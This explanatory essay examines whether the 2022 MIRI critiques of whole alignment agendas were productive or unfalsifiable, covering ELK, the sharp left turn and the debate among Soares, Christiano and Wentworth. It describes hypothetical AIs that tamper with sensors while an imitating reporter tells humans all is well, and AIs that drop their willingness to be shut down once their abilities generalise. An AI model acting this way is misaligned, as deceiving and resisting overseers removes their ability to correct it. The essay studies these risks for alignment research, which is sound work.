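# Were the 2022 critiques of whole AI alignment agendas productive or unfalsifiable?

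## What the 2022 critiques said and how they were made

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend. This matters most when the system is more capable than its designers, because they can no longer check its work themselves. Most researchers work on only part of the problem, within a research agenda, which is a connected programme with a stated goal and a reason to think that reaching the goal would help with alignment. The goal of one agenda is to understand the inner workings of neural networks, and the goal of another is to build machines that avoid stating falsehoods.

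In June and July 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published critiques of the alignment field as a whole. They argued that most alignment research did not address the central problem. Some researchers replied that the critiques were too vague to engage with, were unfalsifiable, or misdescribed the work. Others were glad someone had raised the issue.

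Much of the argument about method is between MIRI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded. MIRI has described part of its research as "deconfusion", which the entry *Deconfusion* on the forum LessWrong defines as learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. ARC prefers to write down a specific training method and then look for a case where it fails.

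### How ARC breaks its own proposals

The fullest example of ARC's approach is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some of the sequences that look good would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The humans would see only a diamond on a pedestal, but the predicting model must contain information about the swap or tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information even when humans cannot check it.

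Christiano and his colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game between a builder and a breaker. Their first round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Attach to the predictor a second output, the "reporter", which answers questions. Train it only on scenes simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case. Suppose the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets (webs of variables linked by probabilities), but with different nets.
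3. The builder says what the reporter ought to do there: translate the machine's variables into the human ones and answer from those.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that would do equally well in training. This one works out what a human would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.
5. The builder may contest the scenario, asking for more detail and looking for inconsistencies.

The breaker wins this round because the humans are right on the easy scenes, so the honest reporter and the human-imitating one give identical answers there. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. Since both reporters have the same error, there is no obvious reason for training to produce the honest one. Once the vault AI finds a trick that no human would spot, the imitator reports that the diamond is safe.

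The builder then proposes that a human operator run the vault, try to fool other humans, and label the results knowing what really happened. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts, so it catches everything the operator could think of but misses attacks that lie outside those concepts. AI assistants could then extend human understanding, but gradient descent may find some knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science would need, so humans could still fail to understand some of what the AI knows. Humans could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain no variable for "diamond".

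To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Either player may leave details vague only if they expect to be able to fill them in, as a mathematician does with an informal proof. If a vague counterexample is hard to make precise, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far. The builder can't dismiss a counterexample as improbable. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, because a method that copes with human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to find another.

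When ARC offered prizes for new ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the breaker had beaten every strategy ARC had thought of. The human-imitating reporter has remained a difficult counterexample since. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl and four co-authors, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, and it does not cover methods that look inside the model.

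Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) treats the game as cooperative. Both players want to learn which plans work, and a good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. A commenter objected that looking for counterexamples this way leads researchers to condition on one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. Demski replied that the builder can always argue back. He also said that ARC played the game on one sub-problem, and that researchers who start from a sub-problem cannot be very confident that their answer will ever fit into a plan for the whole problem.

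The ELK breaker accepts the goal and presents a case where a proposed strategy fails to produce an honest reporter. The critic of a whole agenda, by contrast, grants every step and asks whether AI would be any safer if the researchers got exactly what they are trying to get. This objection cannot be made with a failing test case from within the agenda's own problem, because it concerns the choice of problem. It needs an account of what the central difficulty is, and the rest of the critique depends on that account.

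### Yudkowsky's judgement on the field

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, is a list of forty-three numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, is on course to kill everyone. Most of the points are technical, but the last ones criticise the field. Yudkowsky holds that nearly everyone in AI safety picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish. He adds that the field could not recognise real progress if it occurred, that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, and that every existing plan has holes he could point to at once.

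Yudkowsky also complained that researchers think their job is to propose solutions and someone else's is to refute them. That fits ARC poorly, since Christiano and his colleagues play both builder and breaker. But Yudkowsky argued mostly against types of scheme rather than individual agendas, so a researcher who read the list could not easily tell where her own work was supposed to fail. A month later, Soares criticized specific agendas by name.

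### The premise: a sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, the post that preceded his survey of the field, Soares described what he sees as the central difficulty. He expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities generalise far enough beyond its training for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology and to threaten the world more or less on its own. He predicts that, at the same time, the good behaviour its trainers instilled will prove shallow and fail to carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn.

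His main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their own and their relatives' genes. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough at the time. When humans became able to reason abstractly, their abilities carried over to problems no ancestor had faced, such as landing on the Moon, but their pursuit of fitness did not. Although they could now have eaten and had sex for the sake of their genes, they invented condoms.

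Soares then imagines a company, "OpenMind", that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows objectives stated in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, does not strip-mine in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI's skills still work in new situations, but its willingness to be shut down disappears.

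Soares argues that abilities would survive the change when obedience does not, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. Training therefore pulls a system towards general competence from all sides, which he compares to sliding into a well. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards those of its designers. A competent system also has reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goals are, so growing competence works against the trained habit of accepting it. The argument does not require an AI that can rewrite itself, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own minds.

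The premise therefore rests on an argument about mechanism and on one historical case, human evolution, which Soares calls the only real example we have of intelligence being developed. He lists the usual objections but chooses not to debate them: natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, humans may not be so far above the evolutionary trend, and culture may have been an unrepeatable gain. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, includes a section on the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do.

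Soares thinks alignment is about as hard as mastering any new scientific field, with the added difficulty that humanity must do it before spending much time around AGI. He flatly rejects the view, which readers often attributed to him, that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He is pessimistic because he believes almost nobody is working on the central part of the problem.

### The survey of 12 July 2022

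Soares's post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* is about that belief, and it started most of the argument. Rob Bensinger helped edit it. Soares goes through the field plan by plan. In most sections, an imaginary version of a real researcher argues for a plan in a few lines, and Soares replies under his own name.

He opens with three disclaimers. He considers solving the sharp left turn necessary but not sufficient, so he endorses work on other real problems. He warns that the imaginary speakers are not the real people, and that he has probably misunderstood some proposals or reduced them to stupider versions. And he does not think that someone who makes a poor attempt deserves more blame than someone who makes none. He adds that he is showing how he thinks, not giving full arguments. In a footnote, he admits that he showed a few of the dialogues to the people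 concerned but skipped this step for most of the rest because it delayed the post.

The section on Stuart Armstrong is the exception because it uses a real exchange, drawn from a blog post, Twitter and email. Soares could not work out Armstrong's views from his public writing, so he sent a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to use their own words. Armstrong wants an AI's goals to update correctly whenever its picture of the world changes, which he calls value extrapolation or concept extrapolation. His test case is an image classifier trained on pictures where the facial expression always matches a word written on the image, so the labels could refer to either. If it is later shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, it should notice the ambiguity and ask a human which reading applies. Soares thinks this is worth building but does not see how it helps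 anyone direct a far more capable system toward a goal in the first place.

Armstrong gets to answer that doubt. He says that after years of work, he expects the next insights to come from practical experiments, and that philosophy and mathematics have contributed what they can for now. None of the imaginary researchers gets the same chance. Soares writes that he would have liked to revise every dialogue until it passed an ideological Turing test, meaning that the holders of each view accepted his statement of it as their own. But this one section caused enough delay that he decided the effort would not be worthwhile.

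In another footnote, Soares counts his verdicts. About three approaches with MIRI's support work on a piece of the hard problem, though he thinks the pieces are too small and the progress too slow. One other approach could help with the core of the problem if it succeeded wildly, as could a sufficiently ambitious form of interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks). About two offer modest help. Nine or more assume the key problem away or rest on the hope of avoiding it. The table lists the people involved and Soares's view of each plan.

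| Approach | Who represents it | Soares's view |
|---|---|---|
| Basic theory of minds and optimisation | Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and others with MIRI support | Attacks a piece of the hard problem |
| Natural abstractions: a common, objective format for concepts | John Wentworth | Would settle a big part if its key hypothesis held; he doubts that it does |
| Interpretability | Neel Nanda | Modest help in its current form |
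| Concept extrapolation | Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman | Modest help |
| Truthful AI | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Presupposes a solution |
| ELK | Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano was on holiday | Assumes that abilities come mostly from gradient descent |
| Many narrow AI services in place of one general system | Eric Drexler | Routes around the problem |
| A training method that yields capable and aligned AIs together | Evan Hubinger | Adds further steps to an assumed solution |
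| Careful training, and hope that the problem proves easy | A composite of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah | Does not engage with the problem |
| Training hard on a correct objective | Vivek Hebbar | Assumes that all ability comes from training |
| Aiming at a broad, simple target such as deference to operators | Someone whose name Soares had mislaid | Does not explain how to aim |
| Political agreement among AI developers or states | Andrew Critch | Routes around the problem, and he thinks it unachievable |
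| "Superbabies", or enhancing human intelligence | Nobody | Routes around the problem; probably too slow |

The nine verdicts at the bottom of the table are not fully independent, because Soares rejects six of the plans largely for the same reason, that they have no answer to the sharp left turn. He rejects the other three (services, politics and superbabies) mainly because he expects them to come too late or not at all. With ELK, for example, he argues that an AI might gain its new abilities from somewhere other than gradient descent, as humans gained most of theirs from culture rather than genes, and the reporter would then lose track of what the AI was thinking. If the reporter did keep pace, it would have gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and somebody would have to keep it honest. Christiano replied that this was too vague to help him see why ELK is hard. Someone who does not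 expect a sharp left turn has little reason to accept any of the six verdicts that rest on it.

When Soares praises an agenda, he judges its relevance separately from its chances of success. He does not believe the key hypothesis behind natural abstractions and does not expect the work to succeed, but he welcomes it because success would address the right problem. A hundred such long shots, if fairly independent, would give him hope. He also discloses that MIRI funds, or has offered to fund, most of the researchers he puts in this class, so the funding and the favourable verdicts reflect the same judgement about what matters.

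He says he was pleasantly surprised by how many approaches touched the hard problem. But his impression is that most of the field's working hours go elsewhere, and he sums up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He gives no figures for those hours, and he calls his picture of what newcomers work on subjective and perhaps unfair.

### One verdict in full: Truthful AI

Soares explains his reasoning most fully for the first plan in the survey, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. The paper defines a truthful system as one whose statements are true, whatever it believes, and an honest system as one that says only what it believes. Since perfect truthfulness is impossible, the paper suggests that systems should at least avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the day should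 have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Much of the paper covers the standards and the institutions that would judge compliance, and another part covers training methods.

Soares's imaginary Cotton-Barratt proposes something narrower: training AGIs to be truthful, then asking them whether they are plotting anything and how to fix it. Soares asks how anyone would get truthfulness into the system and keep it there through the sharp left turn, though he doesn't object to truthfulness itself. The plan would make progress on the hard problem only if something about truthfulness made it more likely than other desirable traits to survive the turn, and he has not seen an argument that anything does.

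He then compares the plan with a task that should be easier, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This AI doesn't need to be corrigible (to accept correction and shutdown from its operators), and its target, carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, is simple. Even so, Soares says, nobody has much idea how to build it. Developers could train a system to produce diamond-like things across many environments, but after the sharp left turn it would by default do something else, as humans did with birth control.

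Truth is a harder target to define than diamond, because the definition has to cover what counts as a communication from the AI, what state of mind the operators are in, which translations of alien concepts into human ones are manipulative, and what an honest speaker may leave out. A method that reliably produced a truthful AGI would therefore already include a way to keep a highly capable system directed at a goal its designers chose, and nobody knows how to do that. Soares concludes that the proposal amounts to wishing that the tricky problems were solved, and that Cotton-Barratt is "failing to engage with this hard problem".

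If one accepts the sharp left turn, the argument against truthfulness as a route to alignment is strong. But Evans and colleagues call truthfulness a research problem distinct from alignment. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, they discuss how a truthful system might help to build an aligned one, for example by answering which action its owner would most prefer after long reflection, but they warn that these ideas are particularly speculative. Their case for standards and institutions does not depend on these ideas. Cotton-Barratt replied under the post that Truthful AI had never been an attempt to solve the hard part. His was the first of several complaints that Soares had misdescribed the work he was judging.

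## The case for judging whole agendas

Cotton-Barratt denied that Truthful AI had missed the point, but he did not object to outsiders judging whole agendas. In the same reply to Soares, he wrote that people discussed the hard parts of alignment surprisingly little and that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. He also called it "super healthy" for Soares to complain when he thought people were missing those problems.

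An agenda's own researchers are badly placed to make this kind of complaint. Someone developing a training method can find out by experiment whether it works, but she can't learn from those experiments whether a working method would make AI any safer.

### Success by an agenda's own lights

Soares supposes that an agenda succeeds "by its own lights", meaning that its researchers get everything they were trying to get, and asks whether people would then know how to keep a highly capable system directed at a goal they had chosen. He says he mostly wants more people to attempt the problem at all, and he does not want anyone to filter the attempts strongly by how optimistic he is about them.

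Judging the value of a project's success separately from its likelihood has practical advantages. Research is hard to forecast, and a critic who predicts that a project will fail may underestimate the people doing it. But a project's goal is known from the start, so anyone can ask what reaching it would be worth before spending money on it. Even a very high chance of success is no reason to fund a project from an alignment budget if its goal wouldn't help, while a project with poor prospects may be worth funding if its goal is the right one and there are enough others like it.

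John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes the test. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format. If they do, anyone who mastered it could find the concepts inside an unfamiliar AI, and perhaps select the ones it should pursue. Soares doubts that such a format exists, but if it does, people could still identify an AI's concepts after its abilities had outgrown its training and its picture of the world had changed. He considers this the first step towards directing the AI's motivation at any particular concept.

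Bensinger, reading the draft, asked why Wentworth's work counted when a proposal of Drexler's did not. Drexler wants AI services to communicate in a language expressive enough to let them help humans but too limited to let them become dangerous. Soares replied that Drexler hopes people can avoid ever using the kind of system that Wentworth hopes to understand. Soares expects someone to build such a system before people and narrow services can prevent it.

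People can dispute a pass as well as a fail. One commenter on Soares's post agreed with him about every approach except natural abstractions, which the commenter thought would fall short even if people understood them well, because getting hold of part of an agent's mind would also require knowing the forms in which its brain represents the abstractions, and there may be many equally natural forms. So people who apply the test can still disagree about what alignment requires. By Soares's account, nobody was spending much time on the approach he had passed, since Wentworth had mostly moved on to describing human values.

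For interpretability, Soares names three conditions that success would have to meet:

- The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts inside an AGI that has been through the sharp left turn.
- The AGI happens to have an architecture that makes it especially easy to aim at a chosen concept.
- The tools give people so deep an understanding of the AGI's mind that they can do the aiming.

He doubted all three, though he found this outcome a bit more plausible than the success of natural abstractions. He also thought that interpretability researchers in 2022 were aiming at much lower targets, and that their progress was consistent with never reaching the higher ones. If some researchers did try to solve the sharp left turn, he would count that as a real attempt at the central problem, even though he had little hope for it.

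Soares forecasts "death by problem not assailed". He compares alignment to a field of pandemic preparedness that ignores the true disaster scenarios and spends most of its effort on getting people to eat better to strengthen their immune systems. Such a campaign could succeed completely and leave the world little better prepared for a pandemic. Soares is glad some people are trying to find a way around the hard problem, but he sees their work as contingency planning in a field without a Plan A.

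This complaint is about how the field allocates its effort, which people can change. Between three and six people were doing the kind of theoretical work that MIRI supports, and Soares guesses that at the past decade's pace they would need a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He thinks that if fifty people were doing this work, one of them might find an idea that leads to solving the whole problem. He doesn't present himself as a model, since he worked on the problem for a few years and failed.

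A critic who says that almost nobody is attacking a problem must know what everybody is doing. One commenter on Soares's post claimed to have constructed an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough, and that will still eventually match or exceed human intelligence. The commenter admitted that the proof relies on a realizability assumption (roughly, that the agent's hypotheses include the true one), that nobody could run the agent in its current form, and that training it might take enormously long. But the commenter considered these computer science problems with clear paths forward, and was baffled that Soares and others had left the agent out of their accounts of the field. A single omission is weak evidence of where most working hours go, but it makes Soares's count of serious attempts less certain.

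### Why the field might not correct itself

Researchers could ask Soares's question about their own work, but the institutional argument for outside critics is that they have reasons not to. When LessWrong curated Soares's post in July 2022, the moderator Ruby wrote that a field in which nobody criticises anyone can waste years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote in a January 2024 review of the post that researchers have a conflict of interest because their pay and standing depend on believing that their work is tractable.

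Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, describes how a field could drift towards easy problems even if everyone in it were honest. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and has some toy results after the same few months. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something but can't easily measure whether it improves humanity's chances. When the same thing happens across a whole field, most of those left are working on easy problems.

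Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing. The executive adopts the views of the other, which might permit racing on a loose reading, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing.

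Incentives like these are a good reason to want critics, but they don't show that any particular critic is right. Wentworth himself says that under his selection model, the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on. Critics also have interests. MIRI funds much of the work that Soares approves of. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc into a community mostly separate from the current field. That community would probably favour theoretical work like his own.

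Wentworth's argument is weaker when he turns to psychology. He imagines a third researcher, Carol, who glimpses the core of the ELK problem, finds nowhere to start, and flinches. She goes back to an easier problem and then finds a reason why it is useful. If someone argues her out of that reason, he says, she will promptly find another. On this account, any defence a researcher gives of her agenda is a rationalisation and cannot count in its favour.

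Wentworth apologises for being unfair to the researchers he describes. In 2022 he argued that similar bottlenecks recur across alignment strategies, but in the later post he mostly assumes that the field is streetlighting. He refers anyone who disagrees to a series of his own posts and to Soares's survey. His case against the field therefore relies partly on a survey whose author said he was not providing full arguments.

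Two LessWrong users disagreed about Wentworth's post in the site's later review of posts from 2024. One gave it minus four points and thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. This reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of the people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and repeated a point by another commenter, Leo Gao, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway.

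Gao's point also weakens Soares's complaint. Soares judges the field by the share of its time that goes to the hard problem, but his hope depends on the number of serious attempts. A large field could spend 90% of its time on other things and still make more serious attempts than a small field that spent all of its time on the hard problem. The share would matter more if the other work drew away people who could have made serious attempts, or convinced outsiders that someone was already handling the problem.

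The other reviewer gave the post plus four, found streetlighting and flinching insightful ideas, and said it was very important for the field to be healthy. But the reviewer disagreed that the field should aim to solve one big problem, because people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. Cotton-Barratt had explained his own choices to Soares in similar terms. He could not yet see the hard part clearly, and he feared that if he attacked it too early, he would later think his work had missed the point. He preferred to study several things related to alignment and check now and then whether the central problem had become clearer. He compared this to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who built up general theory around a problem until he could solve it.

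The test is harder to apply to exploratory work, because nobody can say in advance what success would look like. Soares makes some allowance for this when he credits Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy with tackling the hard problem, because their success would leave people less confused about minds and how to aim them. He applied a stricter standard to truthfulness, asking how anyone would make an AGI truthful and keep it that way. Cotton-Barratt thinks that some of the hard parts of truthfulness overlap with those of alignment, so research on it might produce useful knowledge. That could earn Truthful AI partial credit under the standard Soares used for Garrabrant and Kosoy.

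Sweeping criticism can also damage the work that critics want more of. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents. The commenter considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, but when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed.

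Critics with quite different views also judge whole agendas. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is as dismissive of some theoretical work as Wentworth is of most empirical work. It describes Christiano's later research on "heuristic arguments" as roughly an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs. It objects that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude hacks and intuition, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. This objection is mostly about whether the research will succeed, so it would not count against the research under Soares's test.

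### Nine rejections or one?

A commenter called "Not Relevant" objected that Soares rejects the plans on separate premises, so together they may be more promising than each one is alone.

The chance that at least one of Soares's nine rejections is mistaken depends heavily on whether they rest on separate premises. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If the nine are independent, the chance that he is right about all of them is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one is mistaken is about 61%. But if all nine rest on a single premise, they are right or wrong together, and that chance is 10%.

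Six of Soares's nine rejections depend on the sharp left turn, so the post is closer to the single-premise case. If the other three have one premise each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 34%. The true chance may be lower, because his objections to those three are largely the same, or higher, because he could be right about the sharp left turn and still wrong that one of the six plans, such as ELK, would not survive it.

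Even a plan that Soares wrongly rejected might not work. Suppose each wrongly rejected plan has an independent 10% chance of working (again, an invented number).

| Invented assumption | Chance that at least one rejection is mistaken | Chance that at least one wrongly rejected plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate premises | 61% | 9% |
| One premise for six plans, one each for the other three | 34% | 8% |
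| One premise for all nine plans | 10% | 6% |

The figures in the last column are much closer together. Soares is more likely to have made a mistake if the premises are separate, but it would probably affect only one or two plans, whereas a false shared premise would affect all nine. So even if the premises are separate, Not Relevant's objection does less to support the rejected plans than the 61% suggests.

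The chance that the shared premise is false makes far more difference. If it were 50%, the 6% in the bottom row would rise to about 31%. Nine rejections that rest on the same premise are therefore hardly better evidence than a single rejection.

The hundred long shots that would give Soares hope also need to be independent. If they were, and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But the two he describes in most detail, natural abstractions and ambitious interpretability, both depend on people being able to understand an alien mind's concepts, so they could easily fail together. He also considers the possibility that the hard problem doesn't exist. He thinks this is much less likely than one of a hundred researchers succeeding at work that would clearly solve the problem, but he gives no probability for either.

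## The charge that the critiques were too vague to answer

Six of the nine rejections depend on the sharp left turn, so it matters how clearly Soares described it. Christiano thought the description was too vague for anyone to check. He was a well-informed reader, since he had been around MIRI for a long time and suspected he understood Soares and Yudkowsky better than almost anyone outside the organization.

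Christiano had made a related complaint in June 2022, in a reply to *AGI Ruin* that listed his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and backed them with fairly clear arguments, but made confident assertions much stronger than those arguments supported. For example, Yudkowsky holds that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a mistake could kill everyone. Christiano said that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant developers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which doesn't follow.

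Christiano also thought Yudkowsky believed that training a system to imitate human thoughts could not make it powerful, because too much human thinking happens below the surface. A commenter had understood Yudkowsky to mean only that this would not be safe, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. He said imitation could produce a powerful system, but that in the limit the system would be an optimiser that had worked out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that what matters is whether a misaligned optimiser appears before or after the system outperforms humans, and that Yudkowsky had given little argument about when it would appear.

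Another commenter, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's list, thought Christiano had misread a different point in *AGI Ruin*. Some of these misreadings may be Christiano's fault, but if someone who knew Yudkowsky's views this well could mistake a claim about safety for one about feasibility, the original wording was probably unclear.

### Soares's two objections to ELK

The dispute became more specific in July, because Soares and Christiano were arguing about a single agenda. Greenblatt's version of ELK, as Soares describes it, adds an adversary that uses the reporter's answers to bring out the AI's bad behaviour, so that gradient descent can correct it early. The imaginary Greenblatt argues that this isn't asking for much, because if an optimisation process can create an intelligent system, a matching process should be able to decode it.

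Soares sets aside whether the scheme is practical and supposes that the AI takes a sharp left turn while the reporter and adversary are in place. Misalignments the AI had never noticed in itself would then matter, and the developers would have to remove them.

His first objection is that the new abilities might have come from outside gradient descent, as most human abilities came from culture. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI's bad behaviour with gradient descent alone, or at least not quickly.

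His second objection is that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable to the reporter. He imagines an observer who scans mammal brains throughout their evolution, finds hunger, and decodes most of the visual cortex. The animals can't yet represent genetic fitness, so the observer plans to correct their motives once they can. The tools still work on primates. Then one species invents an internal language and abstract concepts, and the observer can't follow its reasoning about topology. A reporter that did keep up would itself need to be very capable, which brings back the problem of keeping it honest.

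### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in a long comment the same day. He thought Soares had named new ways for an AI to gain abilities without saying much about why existing alignment work couldn't handle them. He said the image of a "capabilities well" wouldn't help until Soares described what the well looks like, why it poses problems that gradient descent doesn't, and why particular approaches would fail there. Soares had promised only a sketch of the hard part of alignment in the post that introduced it. Christiano guessed that Soares felt he had already been concrete enough, and said this might be their most serious disagreement.

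Christiano also described what he would have done instead. ARC writes down specific models of how an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training. The AI might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new conditions, reason validly through longer chains of deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. ARC then asks whether a given alignment method would extend along with the ability, and adds any case where it wouldn't to its list of problems. Christiano suspected that Soares was doing something similar informally and had made a mistake, but he couldn't tell, because Soares did his thinking in private.

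He gave four possible sources of an AI's abilities besides gradient descent and explained why none of them looked fatal to ARC's approach.

The first is search, which an AI might run itself to find hypotheses that fit its data or plans that work. Christiano thought that aligning this inner search was much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't reach it directly, so gradient descent would have to learn to align it. This requires that training favour an aligned search, and that an aligned search be nearly as easy to learn as a misaligned one. He tentatively expected ARC's methods to meet the first requirement if they worked at all. He couldn't say much about the second without a clearer alignment scheme, but he saw no reason in principle why it should be hard to meet.

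Patterns of thought might also compete inside the AI, and those that are good at gaining influence might take over even if nothing in the AI predicted that they would be useful. Christiano compares them to ideas that spread because they are good at spreading, and that might one day overpower what people are trying to do. He thinks a large enough neural network might even be catastrophically misaligned before training begins, because patterns of activity compete in a single pass through it. Such competition could be harder to deal with than search, because the optimiser has less control over it. One option is to run deliberate searches powerful enough to find whatever the competition would have found. Christiano called this tough but not obviously impossible, and said ARC would be working on it if it were large enough.

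An AI might also reason about how to think better. Christiano hopes that an already aligned AI will try to do this in an aligned way. In support, he uses Soares's own example of human evolution, arguing that if people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that produced more of it, at least insofar as they controlled their culture.

The last source is new algorithms that the AI designs, which might have alignment problems of their own. Christiano accepts that an AI could want to stay aligned and still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish may build AIs that don't. But the AI would see the problem too and try to solve it. He thinks we should relate to such an AI as we do to future humans, who will face similar problems and whom we can only set up for success. AI would bring both the problems and their solutions sooner.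 He was willing to discuss whether ARC should change its priorities if someone had a general reason to think that new algorithms would be much harder to align than old ones.

The answers about better thinking and new algorithms both assume that the AI is aligned before it starts to improve itself. Soares doubts this because he expects an AI's good behaviour before the turn to be shallow. ELK might not expose this weakness in time, since a reporter can't reveal a misalignment that the AI hasn't detected. This is a serious gap in Christiano's answer, but Soares gives no example of such a misalignment, so ARC had nothing to test its methods against.

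Christiano thought the second objection amounted to either a claim that ELK might be unsolvable or a repeat of the first. ARC aims to keep the reporter up to date as gradient descent changes the model. It usually considers one training step at a time, assuming it has a good reporter before the step and asking how to find a good one afterward. Christiano also rejected the picture of the reporter as a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind, and Mark Xu, a co-author of the ELK paper, separately corrected Soares's description of ELK. Other readers had also asked whether the reporter would need to be superintelligent, and whether ARC would then have to solve a further alignment problem to keep it safe. Christiano admitted that it wouldn't be crazy for Soares to call ARC's hopes for solving ELK too vague to engage with.

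### Two mechanisms from the comments

Christiano's step-by-step approach is most plausible if the model changes only a little between training steps. A commenter on Soares's survey described how it might change a great deal. In what the commenter took to be MIRI's picture, gradient descent is like evolution, and the trained model does its own learning, as a person does over a lifetime. The model would think, learn and plan for a billion subjective seconds, or about 32 years, between gradient descent updates, and a sharp left turn could happen in that time.

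The commenter instead thought that if the training code itself does the kind of learning that people do in a lifetime, the AI might take millions of small turns, such as learning that objects persist while out of sight or that it is a program running on a computer. Each lesson would almost certainly make it more capable, and any of them might damage its alignment.

Another commenter imagined a language model with fixed parameters, connected to data storage and to a simple component that gives it goals. The system would write down hypotheses, test them, record the results and design better prompts for itself. It might become dangerously capable without any further training, and a reporter whose parameters were also fixed would not keep up. The commenter didn't think this particularly likely, but thought it belonged on a list of ways things could go wrong.

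Both scenarios explain how the problem in Soares's first objection could arise, and they narrow the dispute to how much an AI can change before developers update the reporter. Neither proves that ELK would fail. ARC was already considering AIs that keep learning after deployment, and it could ask whether the reporter would be able to follow what the system had learned. But each commenter needed only a paragraph or two to make the objection this specific, so at least some of the vagueness was avoidable.

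### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thought Christiano was asking for the wrong thing. In a summary he called uncharitable, he said Christiano assumed that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem was not the hard part. If it is the hard part, Wentworth argued, people who work only on what they can already state clearly will automatically fail. He expected such work to clarify the rest a little, but so slowly that it might never lead to a solution. He agreed that researchers can easily lose touch with mathematical and physical reality without a concrete statement, but he thought they had to accept that risk because they couldn't solve the problem by ignoring its hardest part.

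Wentworth also argued that people recognise bottlenecks before they can formalise them. Researchers who examine many strategies soon see similar obstacles recur. Someone who focuses on one failure of one strategy may end up with a definition too narrow to apply to any other. He would rather compare similar failures across many strategies and look for a definition that covers them all. Until someone finds one, he thinks researchers should mostly dismiss any strategy that doesn't obviously address the bottlenecks, perhaps spot-checking one now and then. He compared waiting for a formal statement to claiming that nobody has any idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial produces a statistically significant result.

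Finally, he objected that Christiano's method would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown dangers. He called this the exact opposite of a security mindset, which is the habit of questioning the assumptions that make a system look safe.

### What Christiano meant by "concrete"

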